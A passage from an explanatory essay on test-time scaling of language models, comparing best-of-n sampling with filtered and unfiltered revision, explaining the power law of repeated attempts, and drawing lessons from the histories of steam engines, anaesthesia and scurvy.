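4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n answers, then return the one with the highest score.

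A simpler version uses the list as soon as it contains one answer.

The guarantee assumes that the best kind of author is at least e^Δ times as likely as any other kind to write any given answer that reaches γ. Each listed answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the best kind by at least e^Δ.

In the example, a right answer would raise the probability of a careful author from 10% to 77%, but it would also end the search. So the filter can speed up finding the first right answer only if it also accepts answers that are good but not right. Suppose 3% of careless authors' answers and 30% of careful authors' answers are near misses that reach the threshold. One near miss in the prompt raises the probability of a careful author to 53% and the success rate to 16%. Two raise them to 92% and 28%. The simpler version then finds a right answer after about 13 draws on average, instead of 26.

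The saving is larger on harder questions. If right answers were 100 times rarer for both kinds of author but near misses stayed as common as before, independent drawing would take about 2,560 draws and the filtered method about 350. The filtered method could pick out the careful authors by their near misses long before a right answer appeared.

The theorem describes the same pattern. Let M and M_best be the two lower bounds, and let F be the average number of draws needed to fill the list. If m is ln(1/(ε × share of the best authors))/Δ, the number of draws that the first version needs is, apart from logarithmic factors,

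- M, if M ≤ F
- M_best + √(F × (M − M_best)), if M > F

On easy questions there is no guaranteed saving, because independent drawing would probably find the answer before the list was full.

### Why revision without a filter can do worse

The mixture model also shows how revision can lose diversity. If every answer goes back into the prompt, whatever its quality, the sequence of answers has the same distribution as a training document, so all the answers effectively come from one kind of author, picked at random at the start.

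In the example, 90% of such sequences come from careless authors. Each answer is right 3.9% of the time on average, but the right answers are concentrated in a few sequences. The probability that at least one of 26 answers is right falls from 64% with independent drawing to 31% with unfiltered revision, and the average number of draws needed to get a right answer rises from 26 to 90. The same Bayesian reasoning that makes filtered revision efficient therefore makes unfiltered revision worse than best-of-n.

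### Which assumptions real models strain

Real language models are not perfectly Bayesian and can copy earlier answers, whereas in the mixture model those answers matter only as evidence about the author. Gu and colleagues found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B that linked parts of a new answer to matching parts of earlier ones, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. These patterns alone don't prove that copying caused the errors, but they are consistent with the repetition Gu and colleagues saw in the answers.

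A real model can also do better than the theory allows. For a given kind of author, the theory treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones. This rules out revision in the usual sense, where a model finds a mistake in one answer and repairs it in the next. The limit set by the best author may not hold for a model that can revise this way.

The other doubtful assumption is that the score equals the true reward. If a wrong answer gets a high score, the filter puts it in the prompt and makes similar answers more likely. Errors in the scores then affect which answers the model writes as well as which one the algorithm returns. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of overoptimisation.

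### Experiments with the filter

Yu and colleagues tested the simpler version with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking, on four sets of math problems and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Prompts contained at most three earlier answers. Filtered revision consistently beat best-of-n with the same number of answers. The advantage persisted or grew with n on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (a set of 30 competition problems), while best-of-n gradually caught up on the other three benchmarks. Filtered revision also won when they stopped every method as soon as best-of-n finished.

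The revision prompts asked the model to criticise the earlier answers first, so some of the gain could have come from the criticism. But filtered revision also did best on MATH-500 when all the methods used nearly the same instructions and none asked for criticism.

These results support the algorithm more than the theory behind it. The benchmark answers are either right or wrong, so if the scores were accurate, only right answers would reach a high threshold, and the filter could not help find the first right answer. The gain over best-of-n must therefore depend partly on imperfect scores, which the theorem excludes. With a different reward model, filtered revision's accuracy fell slightly at large n, possibly because of overoptimisation.

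Revision without a filter also did better than the mixture model predicts. With 128 answers per problem on MATH-500, it was slightly worse than best-of-n on the three easiest difficulty levels but substantially better on the two hardest. The language model may have been using the content of earlier answers, not just inferring who wrote them.

### Experiments that favour independent drawing

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested three early families of reasoning models: QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and LIMO. On 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the final answer from each solution, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue for 40 extra steps. The models corrected fewer than 10% of their wrong answers. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the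 time, but its accuracy fell because it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

With QwQ and R1, independent drawing was more likely than extending a single line of reasoning to produce at least one right answer, and it improved more with extra computation. However, a line of reasoning in progress may be harder to abandon than a finished answer in a new prompt.

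Gu and colleagues compared revising complete answers with drawing them independently, using Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 30 mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. Independent drawing did better when both methods produced the same number of answers. The researchers tested three possible reasons for the difference.

One difference was that independent drawing ended with a vote or a selection step, while revision returned its last answer. Giving revision the same final step narrowed the gap on programming problems but did not close it. On mathematics problems, the gap remained or grew even with a perfect selector, so revision must have been producing fewer distinct attempts that could succeed.

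Another possibility was that long prompts harm the model. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with the longest prompt. Choosing the best of eight answers gave 77.8% in both cases.

The evidence supported the remaining explanation, lost diversity. The researchers used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the answers were, with a maximum score of 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming problems, the average similarity was 0.877 for independent answers and 0.963 when each prompt contained the previous answer. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with almost the same argument, when the right answer was 735.

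Better feedback reduced the problem. When the researchers reported errors from all the tests, including those normally hidden from the model, revision did as well as independent drawing for two of three models. Developers rarely have feedback this complete, but the result suggests that earlier answers do less harm when the prompt also describes their errors.

### When earlier answers trap later ones

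Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how quickly revision gets stuck. They call a group of similar answers an attractor if the process tends to move into it and then has less than a 10% chance of leaving at each step. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of sequences entered an attractor within the first four steps.

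An attractor is harmless if its answers are right. To find harmful ones, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of sequences on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, only one of the two attractors contained a right answer. They estimate that escaping wrong attractors when a right one is reachable could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

The proposed remedy is to switch between language models at random, since an answer that traps one model may not trap another. The experiment mixed GPT OSS 120B with two weaker models. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of 60 answers was right. Revision here means recursive self-aggregation, in which the model writes 12 answers per round, each based on three random answers from the previous round.

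| Benchmark | Independent, GPT OSS only | Independent, mixed | Revision, GPT OSS only | Revision, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 82.8 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| AMO-Bench-P | 64.5 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Reasoning Gym Games | 79.0 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 |

Mixing models helped revision but not independent drawing, so the weaker models probably did not contribute many solutions of their own. In one case, GPT OSS kept giving the same wrong answer until a weaker model's very different wrong answer appeared in the prompt. GPT OSS then identified the inconsistency and reached the right answer two steps later.

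The table shows the most successful of three revision methods. Averaged over all three methods and benchmarks, revision with GPT OSS alone scored 75.1%, independent drawing with GPT OSS scored 75.4%, and revision with mixed models scored 77.3%. Revision with a single model therefore had no overall advantage over independent drawing, even though two of the methods used extra calls for feedback or summaries. Trapping was less common on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where 8% to 26% of single-model sequences entered an attractor within four steps.

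### Combining independent drawing and revision

Revision can make each new answer better while making a set of answers less varied, so the best method depends on how many more answers a developer will draw. Gu and colleagues put the results of several rounds of revision in the prompt and then drew new answers in parallel. The earlier answers could improve a single new answer, but when they drew several and selected the best, starting from the question alone worked better.

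Reward-filtered sampling combines independent drawing with revision. It draws answers independently until one scores above a fixed threshold, then adds that answer to the prompt for later draws. Yu and colleagues also tried always keeping the three highest-scoring answers, which did worse, especially at small n. On a hard problem, all three may be wrong, and putting them in the prompt makes similar answers more likely. With a threshold, the prompt stays empty in that case, so the answers stay varied.

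Variety is also more useful early in the search than late. Rance and colleagues found that mixed models solved more problems at some point but also abandoned more right answers, so using GPT OSS alone gave the highest final accuracy. They then picked GPT OSS about 83% of the time at the start and raised this steadily to 100% by the end. This cost less than using GPT OSS throughout and improved final accuracy on both benchmarks they report, by 2.2 percentage points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 on Reasoning Gym Games.

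## How can a proposed explanation be tested?

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, filtered revision beat best-of-n partly for reasons that their theory excludes. A method can therefore succeed even if its explanation is wrong or incomplete. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised papers that fail to separate explanation from speculation. One way to separate them is to derive predictions from the proposed explanation that could be false, then check them.

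1. Define the output distribution and the measure of success. For best-of-n, this means specifying the base model, the reward model and n, and whether success means a high score, a high win rate or a correct answer.
2. State each assumption as a measurable quantity, such as the share of pairs that the reward model misorders.
3. Derive an upper and a lower bound on the result. If they are far apart, the theory is compatible with almost anything.
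4. Predict a curve from data that do not include the curve itself.
5. Change the supposed cause, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the effect changes as predicted.
6. Work out what rival explanations predict, and look for a case where the predictions differ.

### A worked case: the power law of repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each and measured the pass rate, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. (They call it coverage, but it is not the coverage in the regret bounds.) The pass rate is the accuracy of best-of-n with a perfect selector, and real selectors can be far less accurate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, the pass rate rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range,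 the largest accuracy gain with voting or a reward model as the selector was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

On many tasks, the pass rate followed a power law:

−ln(pass rate) ≈ a × n^(−b)

Every tenfold increase in n then divides the left-hand side by the same factor. The fit was only approximate, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs.

The power law is surprising because on a single problem with success rate p, the failure rate after n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that failure rates on individual problems fall exponentially. They attributed the power law to the spread of single-attempt success rates across problems.

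To derive it, let h(p) be the density of these success rates. The average failure rate after n attempts is

failure rate = integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − p)^n × h(p) dp

Suppose that h(p) is close to c × p^(b−1) when p is small. For large n, only problems with a tiny p are still unsolved, so we can use this approximation throughout. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, then substitute z = n × p. Since (1 − z/n)^n approaches e^(−z),

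failure rate ≈ c × n^(−b) × (integral from 0 to infinity of z^(b−1) × e^(−z) dz)

The integral does not depend on n, so the failure rate falls as n^(−b). When the failure rate is small, it is almost equal to −ln(pass rate), which gives the power law. Conversely, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero. The theory therefore gives an exact rate of improvement rather than a one-sided bound.

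Suppose half of the problems in a benchmark have a success rate of 30%, a quarter have 3%, an eighth have 0.3%, and so on. The average success rate is 15.8%. The table compares this mixed benchmark with one where every problem has that average rate.

| Attempts | Unsolved, identical problems | Unsolved, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.000003% | 23% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 11% |

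On the mixed benchmark, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the share of unsolved problems, so b is about 0.3. Within each group of problems, the unsolved share falls exponentially, but once the model has solved nearly all of one group, most of the remaining failures come from harder groups.

### How well the explanation has held up

If the hard problems cause the power law, data without hard problems should not follow one. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to fulfil harmful requests. The failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, and every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. This supports the explanation, but other researchers had already reported the exception, so it was not a new prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated b both from the spread of success rates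 and from the curve itself. The two estimates agreed well on mathematics problems, but they came from the same attempts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They used small samples to forecast pass rates for up to 1,000 attempts, then compared the forecasts with data from 10,000 attempts per problem. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot worked badly and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasting method consistently underestimated pass rates at large n. The best forecasts came from fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and failures, with extra attempts on the hardest problems. These results were consistent with the idea that the spread of success rates determines the curve,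 but they counted against the earlier way of estimating that spread. The two papers share several authors, so the test was not fully independent.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on newly trained models. They first fitted a similar model to 106 small language models and used it to predict which would have the highest pass rate given equal computation for answering, which allows smaller models more attempts. The prediction was that small models trained on far more text than usual would do best. The researchers then trained such models, and these outperformed the conventional ones. This tested the predicted ranking of the models, but not the exponent b.

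Removing the hard problems would be a direct test. If the mixed benchmark kept only the problems with success rates of 30% and 3%, the unsolved share would be 26% after ten attempts, 1.6% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. Researchers would have to identify the hard problems with one set of attempts and measure the curve with another, because a problem can look hard after a few unlucky attempts.

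Meir and colleagues simulated a procedure that discards each problem once the model solves it, so the remaining problems get harder with every round. Their theory predicts that the number of unsolved problems, divided by the number solved in the next round, rises in a straight line with slope 1/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems, this line gave b = 0.34, the same value as the ordinary curve. However, the simulation reused the attempts that had produced the ordinary curve, so the agreement is weak evidence about the cause.

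A rival explanation is that attempts at the same problem are not independent, for example because a model does unusually well in some sessions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of 0.40 between attempts, while differences between sessions produced only 0.0007. This rules out session effects for the small Llama model they studied, but not other explanations that also treat attempts as independent, such as Levi's earlier one based on memorisation.

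Nobody has fully explained why success rates are spread this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives part of the spread from a simple linear model's remaining errors, and this part shrinks as the model learns. Measuring a model's success rates on one benchmark throughout training could test that idea. The theory also covers only independent attempts, so it cannot explain iterative refinement.

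### Bounds, predictions and averages

Someone who knew only the mixed benchmark's average success rate of 15.8% might apply it to every problem. This never underestimates the pass rate, because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, so variation in p between problems raises the average failure rate. After 100 attempts, the calculation gives almost 100%, while the true pass rate is 77%. Bay and Yearick call such a curve "an upper bound, not a prediction". A pass rate of 20% would also satisfy the bound, so the bound cannot explain why we observe 77%. The usual KL formula for best-of-n has the same limitation when the base model often repeats itself.

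A prediction can also look more accurate than it is. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, used best-of-n to choose text in a particular user's style, with word overlap with the user's own text as the true reward. They predicted the average reward for up to 30 samples from four measured quantities:

- the share of users for whom the reward model gives almost no signal
- the share of prompts on which its scores correlate negatively with the true reward
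- the average correlation on the other prompts
- the average correlation on the prompts where it is negative

The average error was below 3% of the reward. But if selection raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.44, a 3% error is about a third of the gain. The researchers also seem to have measured the four quantities on the same prompts as the curves, so this was not a test on new data.

Their results also show that an average can hide opposite effects on different prompts. In a task of writing titles for scholarly papers, a reward model trained on all users together did no better on average than random selection. Its scores correlated negatively with the true reward on 46% of prompts, so larger samples tended to help on some prompts and hurt on others.

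Majority voting is a more extreme case. Bay and Yearick prove that with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches 100% on some problems and zero on the rest. For the small Llama model, average accuracy levelled off at 45%, although 88% of problems had at least one correct answer among the 256 samples. To support a claim about individual prompts, researchers have to run a method several times on each prompt and report how often it makes the answers worse.

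### Measuring what the theorems assume

For answers that are right or wrong, the coverage coefficient is one divided by the base model's success rate, so repeated sampling can estimate it. The estimate is poor for hard prompts, because if 300 draws contain no correct answer, we know only that the success rate is below 1%, with about 95% confidence. The average coefficient can also be misleading. In the mixed benchmark it is infinite, because each group of problems is half as large as the previous one but needs ten times as many draws. Yet half of the problems need only about three draws on average. Researchers should therefore report how coverage varies between prompts.

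For open-ended answers, we can use an actual better model as the comparator. We draw answers from it and compute each answer's probability under the comparator, g(y), and under the base model, p(y). The quantity E_M in Sriraman and Block's bound is then the average over these answers of

max(0, 1 − M × p(y)/g(y))

This value lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 answers to different prompts are enough to estimate its average to within about three percentage points. The coefficient C, which is the average of g(y)/p(y), is much harder to estimate because a single rare answer can dominate the average.

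Measuring reward-model error requires special attention to the highest scores. Best-of-100 returns an answer from the top 1% of the ranking 63% of the time, but a random sample of 100 answers contains only about one such answer. A better method is to generate and score many answers per prompt, then have people judge equal numbers from different parts of the ranking. Suppose they find these shares of good answers:

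- 40% in the top 1%
- 70% in the next 9%
- 50% in the remaining 90%

Best-of-n picks from the top 1% of answers with probability 1 − 0.99^n, from the next 9% with probability 0.99^n − 0.9^n, and from the rest with probability 0.9^n. The predicted share of good answers is therefore 52% at n = 1, 60% at n = 10 and 51% at n = 100. Running best-of-n on new prompts would test this prediction.

The final judge also should not share the reward model's errors. To check this, we can collect pairs of answers that people have compared and see where each model disagrees with them. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 20% of all pairs, but on 50% of the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. The judge would then confirm many of the reward model's mistakes, and the measured win rate would be too high. Judges can also share errors with each other. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine AI judges whose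 errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes gave about as much information as two independent ones.

Length is a likely source of shared errors. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued improvements that made summaries shorter, and an AI judge with the same bias would not detect the error. Researchers can test for this bias by padding answers with repetition and having the judge compare them with the originals, in both orders. If the padded version wins more than half the time, the judge has a length bias. Researchers can also adjust win rates statistically for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does. But an answer may be longer because it contains useful examples, so the adjustment can remove part of a real improvement. Reporting both the raw and adjusted win rates is safer.

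### A study of why refinement works

If people prefer a refinement method's answers to answers generated in one attempt, the gain could come from extra computation, seeing an earlier answer, general advice in the feedback, or feedback specific to that earlier answer. A study with four arms could separate these causes.

| Arm | What the model receives before each new answer |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Only the prompt |
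| No feedback | The prompt, its previous answer and a request to improve it |
| Mismatched feedback | The same, plus feedback written for another answer to the same prompt |
| Real feedback | The same, plus feedback written for its previous answer |

All arms should use the same base model, start from the same first answer and have the same token budget, including the tokens needed to read earlier answers and write feedback. Arms without feedback can use the tokens they save to generate more answers. The same reward model should choose the final answer in every arm, so that selection does not favour one of them. Human raters then compare the final answers in random order, without knowing which arm produced them. An AI judge could replace most of the raters if it passes the checks above.

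The mismatched arm applies the idea behind Melcer and colleagues' wrong-label experiments to single answers. The main outcomes would have these meanings:

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Real feedback does no better than best-of-n | Refinement has no clear advantage over spending the same computation on independent answers |
| No feedback beats best-of-n | Seeing an earlier answer helps, even without criticism |
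| Mismatched feedback beats no feedback | General advice helps |
| Real feedback beats both mismatched and no feedback | Feedback about the particular answer helps |

The last outcome requires two comparisons because mismatched feedback could make an answer worse by describing faults it doesn't have. If real feedback beat mismatched feedback but tied with no feedback, we could conclude that wrong feedback hurts, but not that accurate feedback helps.

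To detect a win rate of 55% instead of 50% with a probability of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, each pair of arms needs about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons

The table of outcomes involves five pairs of arms: real feedback against each of the other three, no feedback against best-of-n, and mismatched feedback against no feedback. Testing five pairs increases the risk of a false positive, so a standard correction lowers the significance level to 1%. This replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the requirement to about 1,170 comparisons per pair, or 5,800 in total.

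Each comparison between a given pair of arms should use a different prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at each problem are only about as informative as two independent attempts per problem. Extra answers to the same prompts would probably add little information to this comparison too.

These numbers apply to a five-point difference in the raters' own verdicts, which will be smaller than the true difference if raters make mistakes. If every pair has one better answer and raters err independently and equally often, the 73% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' researchers implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. A true win rate of 55% would appear as 53.4%, and detecting it would take more than twice as many comparisons.

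## How have medicine and engineering used methods they could not yet explain?

Developers use best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement although no theory fully explains either. Engineers and doctors have also often used methods they could not fully explain. Steam engines, general anaesthesia and the cure for scurvy all worked before anyone could say why, but the missing explanation mattered much more in some cases than in others.

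### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Mine owners used these engines to pump out water, and more than 100 were running by 1733.

James Watt noticed that much of the steam did no work because it only reheated the cylinder after each spray of cold water had cooled it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. His engines entered service in 1776 and did roughly twice as much work with the same fuel. Watt understood this loss well enough to reduce it, but he had no theory of how efficient an engine could become.

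The French engineer Sadi Carnot provided one in 1824. He argued that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, which can also run backwards and use work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. In modern terms, the largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%.

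To see why, suppose an engine could turn 25 of every 100 joules of heat into work between these temperatures and release the other 75 into the condenser. We could use 19 joules of that work to run a reversible engine backwards, which would take 81 joules from the condenser and return 100 to the boiler. The boiler would lose no heat overall, and the two engines would produce 6 joules of work just by cooling the condenser, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

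Carnot derived his limit on the efficiency of heat engines from the false assumption that heat is a fluid that engines do not use up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) corrected this assumption in 1850 and 1851 without changing the limit.

Watt's engines turned only a few per cent of their fuel's energy into work, so Carnot's analysis implied that engines could be much more efficient. It also separated changes that could raise the limit on efficiency from changes that could not. Replacing steam with another vapour does not change the limit, but using steam at 200 °C raises it to 36%. Engineers were already building high-pressure engines, which use hotter steam, and the theory explained why these could save fuel. The lower bounds on regret that Huang and colleagues proved are similar, because they apply to every algorithm and fall only with better coverage or a more accurate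 reward model.

### General anaesthesia

In October 1846, the dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston. Surgeons adopted it quickly, but half a century passed before anyone found a pattern linking the various anaesthetics. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants, recounts how Hans Horst Meyer (1899) and Charles Ernest Overton (1901) discovered that anaesthetics are more potent if they dissolve more easily in fat. Potency is roughly proportional to solubility, so a gas that dissolves ten times as well in olive oil works at about a tenth of the concentration.

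For decades, the dominant explanation was that anaesthetics dissolve in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disrupt them. But in 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found the same correlation in firefly luciferase, a protein they tested with no fat present. Anaesthetics could therefore be binding to greasy pockets in proteins, and the correlation alone was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

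Other evidence counts against the membrane theory. According to *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?*, some anaesthetics have mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in potency. Some molecules very similar to anaesthetics dissolve in fat just as well but don't anaesthetise. *Inhaled Anesthetics* cautions that the mirror-image forms differ less in potency in living animals than in laboratory preparations. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* adds that most experiments that found changes in membranes used far higher concentrations than patients receive.

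Research has since focused on proteins in the membranes of nerve cells. Many anaesthetics act on GABA-A receptors, which reduce nerve activity, while ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* notes that it is still unclear which of these targets matter most for anaesthesia in patients. The drugs may not all work by the same mechanism.

Doctors could make anaesthesia safer without knowing how it worked, because they could measure its effects directly. In 1847, John Snow designed an inhaler that controlled the concentration of ether, and he described the stages a patient passes through as the dose increases. Anaesthetists now use the minimum alveolar concentration as a starting point for dosing each inhaled drug. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* defines it as the concentration that prevents movement in response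 to a painful stimulus in half of subjects.

Monitoring lets anaesthetists adjust to the individual patient. A pulse oximeter clipped to a finger shows a drop in blood oxygen whether the cause is too much anaesthetic, a blocked airway or a disconnected tube. The anaesthetist can respond without knowing which protein the drug acts on.

The number of samples in best-of-n is also a kind of dose, and developers can choose it from measured results, as HedgeTune does. Monitoring is harder to copy, because best-of-n does not measure the true reward of the answer it returns, whereas an anaesthetist sees a patient's oxygen level within seconds.

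### Scurvy

Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C and was once a leading cause of death on long voyages. In May 1747, James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, chose 12 sailors with similar symptoms, gave them the same basic diet and divided them into six pairs. Each pair received a different daily treatment:

- cider
- elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid)
- vinegar
- seawater
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients
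- two oranges and a lemon

The fruit ran out after six days. By then, one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered enough to nurse the rest.

The trial did not lead Lind to the right explanation of scurvy. Hemilä (2022), in *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*, notes that the trial takes up three pages of Lind's book of about 350 pages, which names damp air as the main cause of the disease. Lind also recommended a concentrated juice that would keep on long voyages, according to the James Lind Library, but making it required heat, which destroys vitamin C.

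The Admiralty approved a daily ration of lemon juice in 1795. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two from 1806 to 1810.

One popular explanation was that the acid in the juice cured scurvy. In August 1800, the naval physician Thomas Trotter claimed in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that citric acid crystals worked as well as fresh fruit. The pure acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients must have recovered for some other reason, perhaps because they also ate fresh food. Lind's trial was already evidence against acids in general, since neither vinegar nor elixir of vitriol had cured anyone. Lind also described a marine who developed scurvy after taking the elixir for three weeks. But the trial had not tested citric acid on its own, so it could not refute Trotter's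 claim.

Around 1860, the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. An essay on the blog Idle Words (2010) suggests that it preferred to buy from British plantations, and that limes seemed even better than lemons because they were more acidic. Trotter's letter, written 60 years before the switch, confirms that the belief about acid existed but is weak evidence of the Admiralty's reasoning. Chick emphasises that people called the juice of both fruits "lime juice", so the switch may hardly have looked like a change.

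Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) found preserved lime juice useless in animal experiments. The navy was slow to notice because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear, and steamships had made voyages much shorter.

The crews of an 1875 Arctic expedition took lime juice but still suffered badly from scurvy by the end of the first winter. The crew of the Investigator, which sailed to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, had stayed almost free of the disease for two years. An Admiralty inquiry failed to explain the 1875 outbreak.

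Some doctors began to doubt citrus juice and blamed tainted meat instead. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, describes an experiment that seemed to support them. Monkeys fed meat from a freshly opened tin did not get scurvy, but monkeys fed meat from a tin left open for days did. A third group ate the old meat with an apple or a banana every day and developed a milder form. Apples and bananas contain little vitamin C, so this was a poor test of whether fruit prevents scurvy. The article describes the experiment as too small to settle the question but still favours the tainted-meat theory over a "hypothetical" substance in vegetables.

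Robert Scott planned his Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 around the same theory. For a sledge journey in 1902, he replaced preserved meat with seal meat, which his men boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. The boiling destroyed its vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy.

Researchers rediscovered the cure for scurvy before they identified vitamin C. In 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich showed that guinea pigs develop scurvy on a diet of grain, which gave researchers a way to test foods on animals. The 1918 experiments used such tests to show that lime juice was a weak remedy. Albert Szent-Györgyi did not isolate vitamin C until 1928, and he showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Identifying the vitamin helped explain facts that had seemed contradictory, such as why explorers who ate fresh bear meat stayed healthy without fruit.

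### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) compares using answers without explanations to taking out a loan, because we benefit now and may find the explanation later, or never. One of his examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and, according to its package insert, works by an unknown mechanism. Another is aspirin, which he says chemists discovered in 1897. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, which is too late, because the work that year added detail about how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins.

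One of Zittrain's three reasons to worry about this debt is that it is hard to predict how an unexplained method will behave in unusual conditions, as the navy discovered with lime juice.

Methods that work well separately can interact badly. In 2011, two Amazon sellers of the same biology book were apparently using simple pricing rules. Seller A charged 99.83% of seller B's price, and seller B charged 127.059% of seller A's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and they eventually passed $1.7 million.

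Companies may be satisfied with answers without explanations. If they also keep their data and tools private, the academics who most want to find the explanations may be unable to.

He accepts that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He proposes keeping track of where we rely on unexplained methods and looking hardest for explanations where mistakes would be most serious.

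### What trials can and cannot establish

Someone could reply that controlled trials make an explanation unnecessary. If researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or a comparison group, the groups differ only by the treatment and by chance. A difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is then evidence that the treatment works, whatever the mechanism.

Relying on a theory can also be worse than relying on a trial. Sir John Pringle, president of the Royal Society, thought that putrefaction caused scurvy and that malt cured it. According to Hemilä, his position made malt a more respectable remedy than lemons long after Lind's trial. If the navy had ignored the theories and repeated the trial with more sailors, it might have adopted lemon juice decades earlier.

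This reply is convincing for the exact treatment in the trial, but a trial measures the average effect of one preparation, at one dose, on one group of people. It can easily miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, we can be fairly confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. Trials also cannot cover every combination of treatments, since ten drugs form 1,013 combinations of two or more.

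A trial that combines several measures also cannot show which one worked. James Cook lost nobody to scurvy on his voyage of 1772 to 1775, but he used many remedies at once. Hemilä argues that Cook's success therefore delayed the identification of the cure. Test-Time Preference Optimization has the same problem because it combines revision with selection.

When a treatment changes, a new trial can show whether it still works, but someone first has to realise that the change matters. The navy could have compared limes with lemons in 1860, but apparently saw no need. An explanation helps by identifying which changes call for a new test.

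Likewise, a human win rate for best-of-n applies to the base model, reward model, number of samples and kinds of prompts in the experiment. The theorems on regret give a reason to repeat the measurement after n increases, or after a change that could worsen the base model's coverage or the reward model's accuracy.

### The methods people remember

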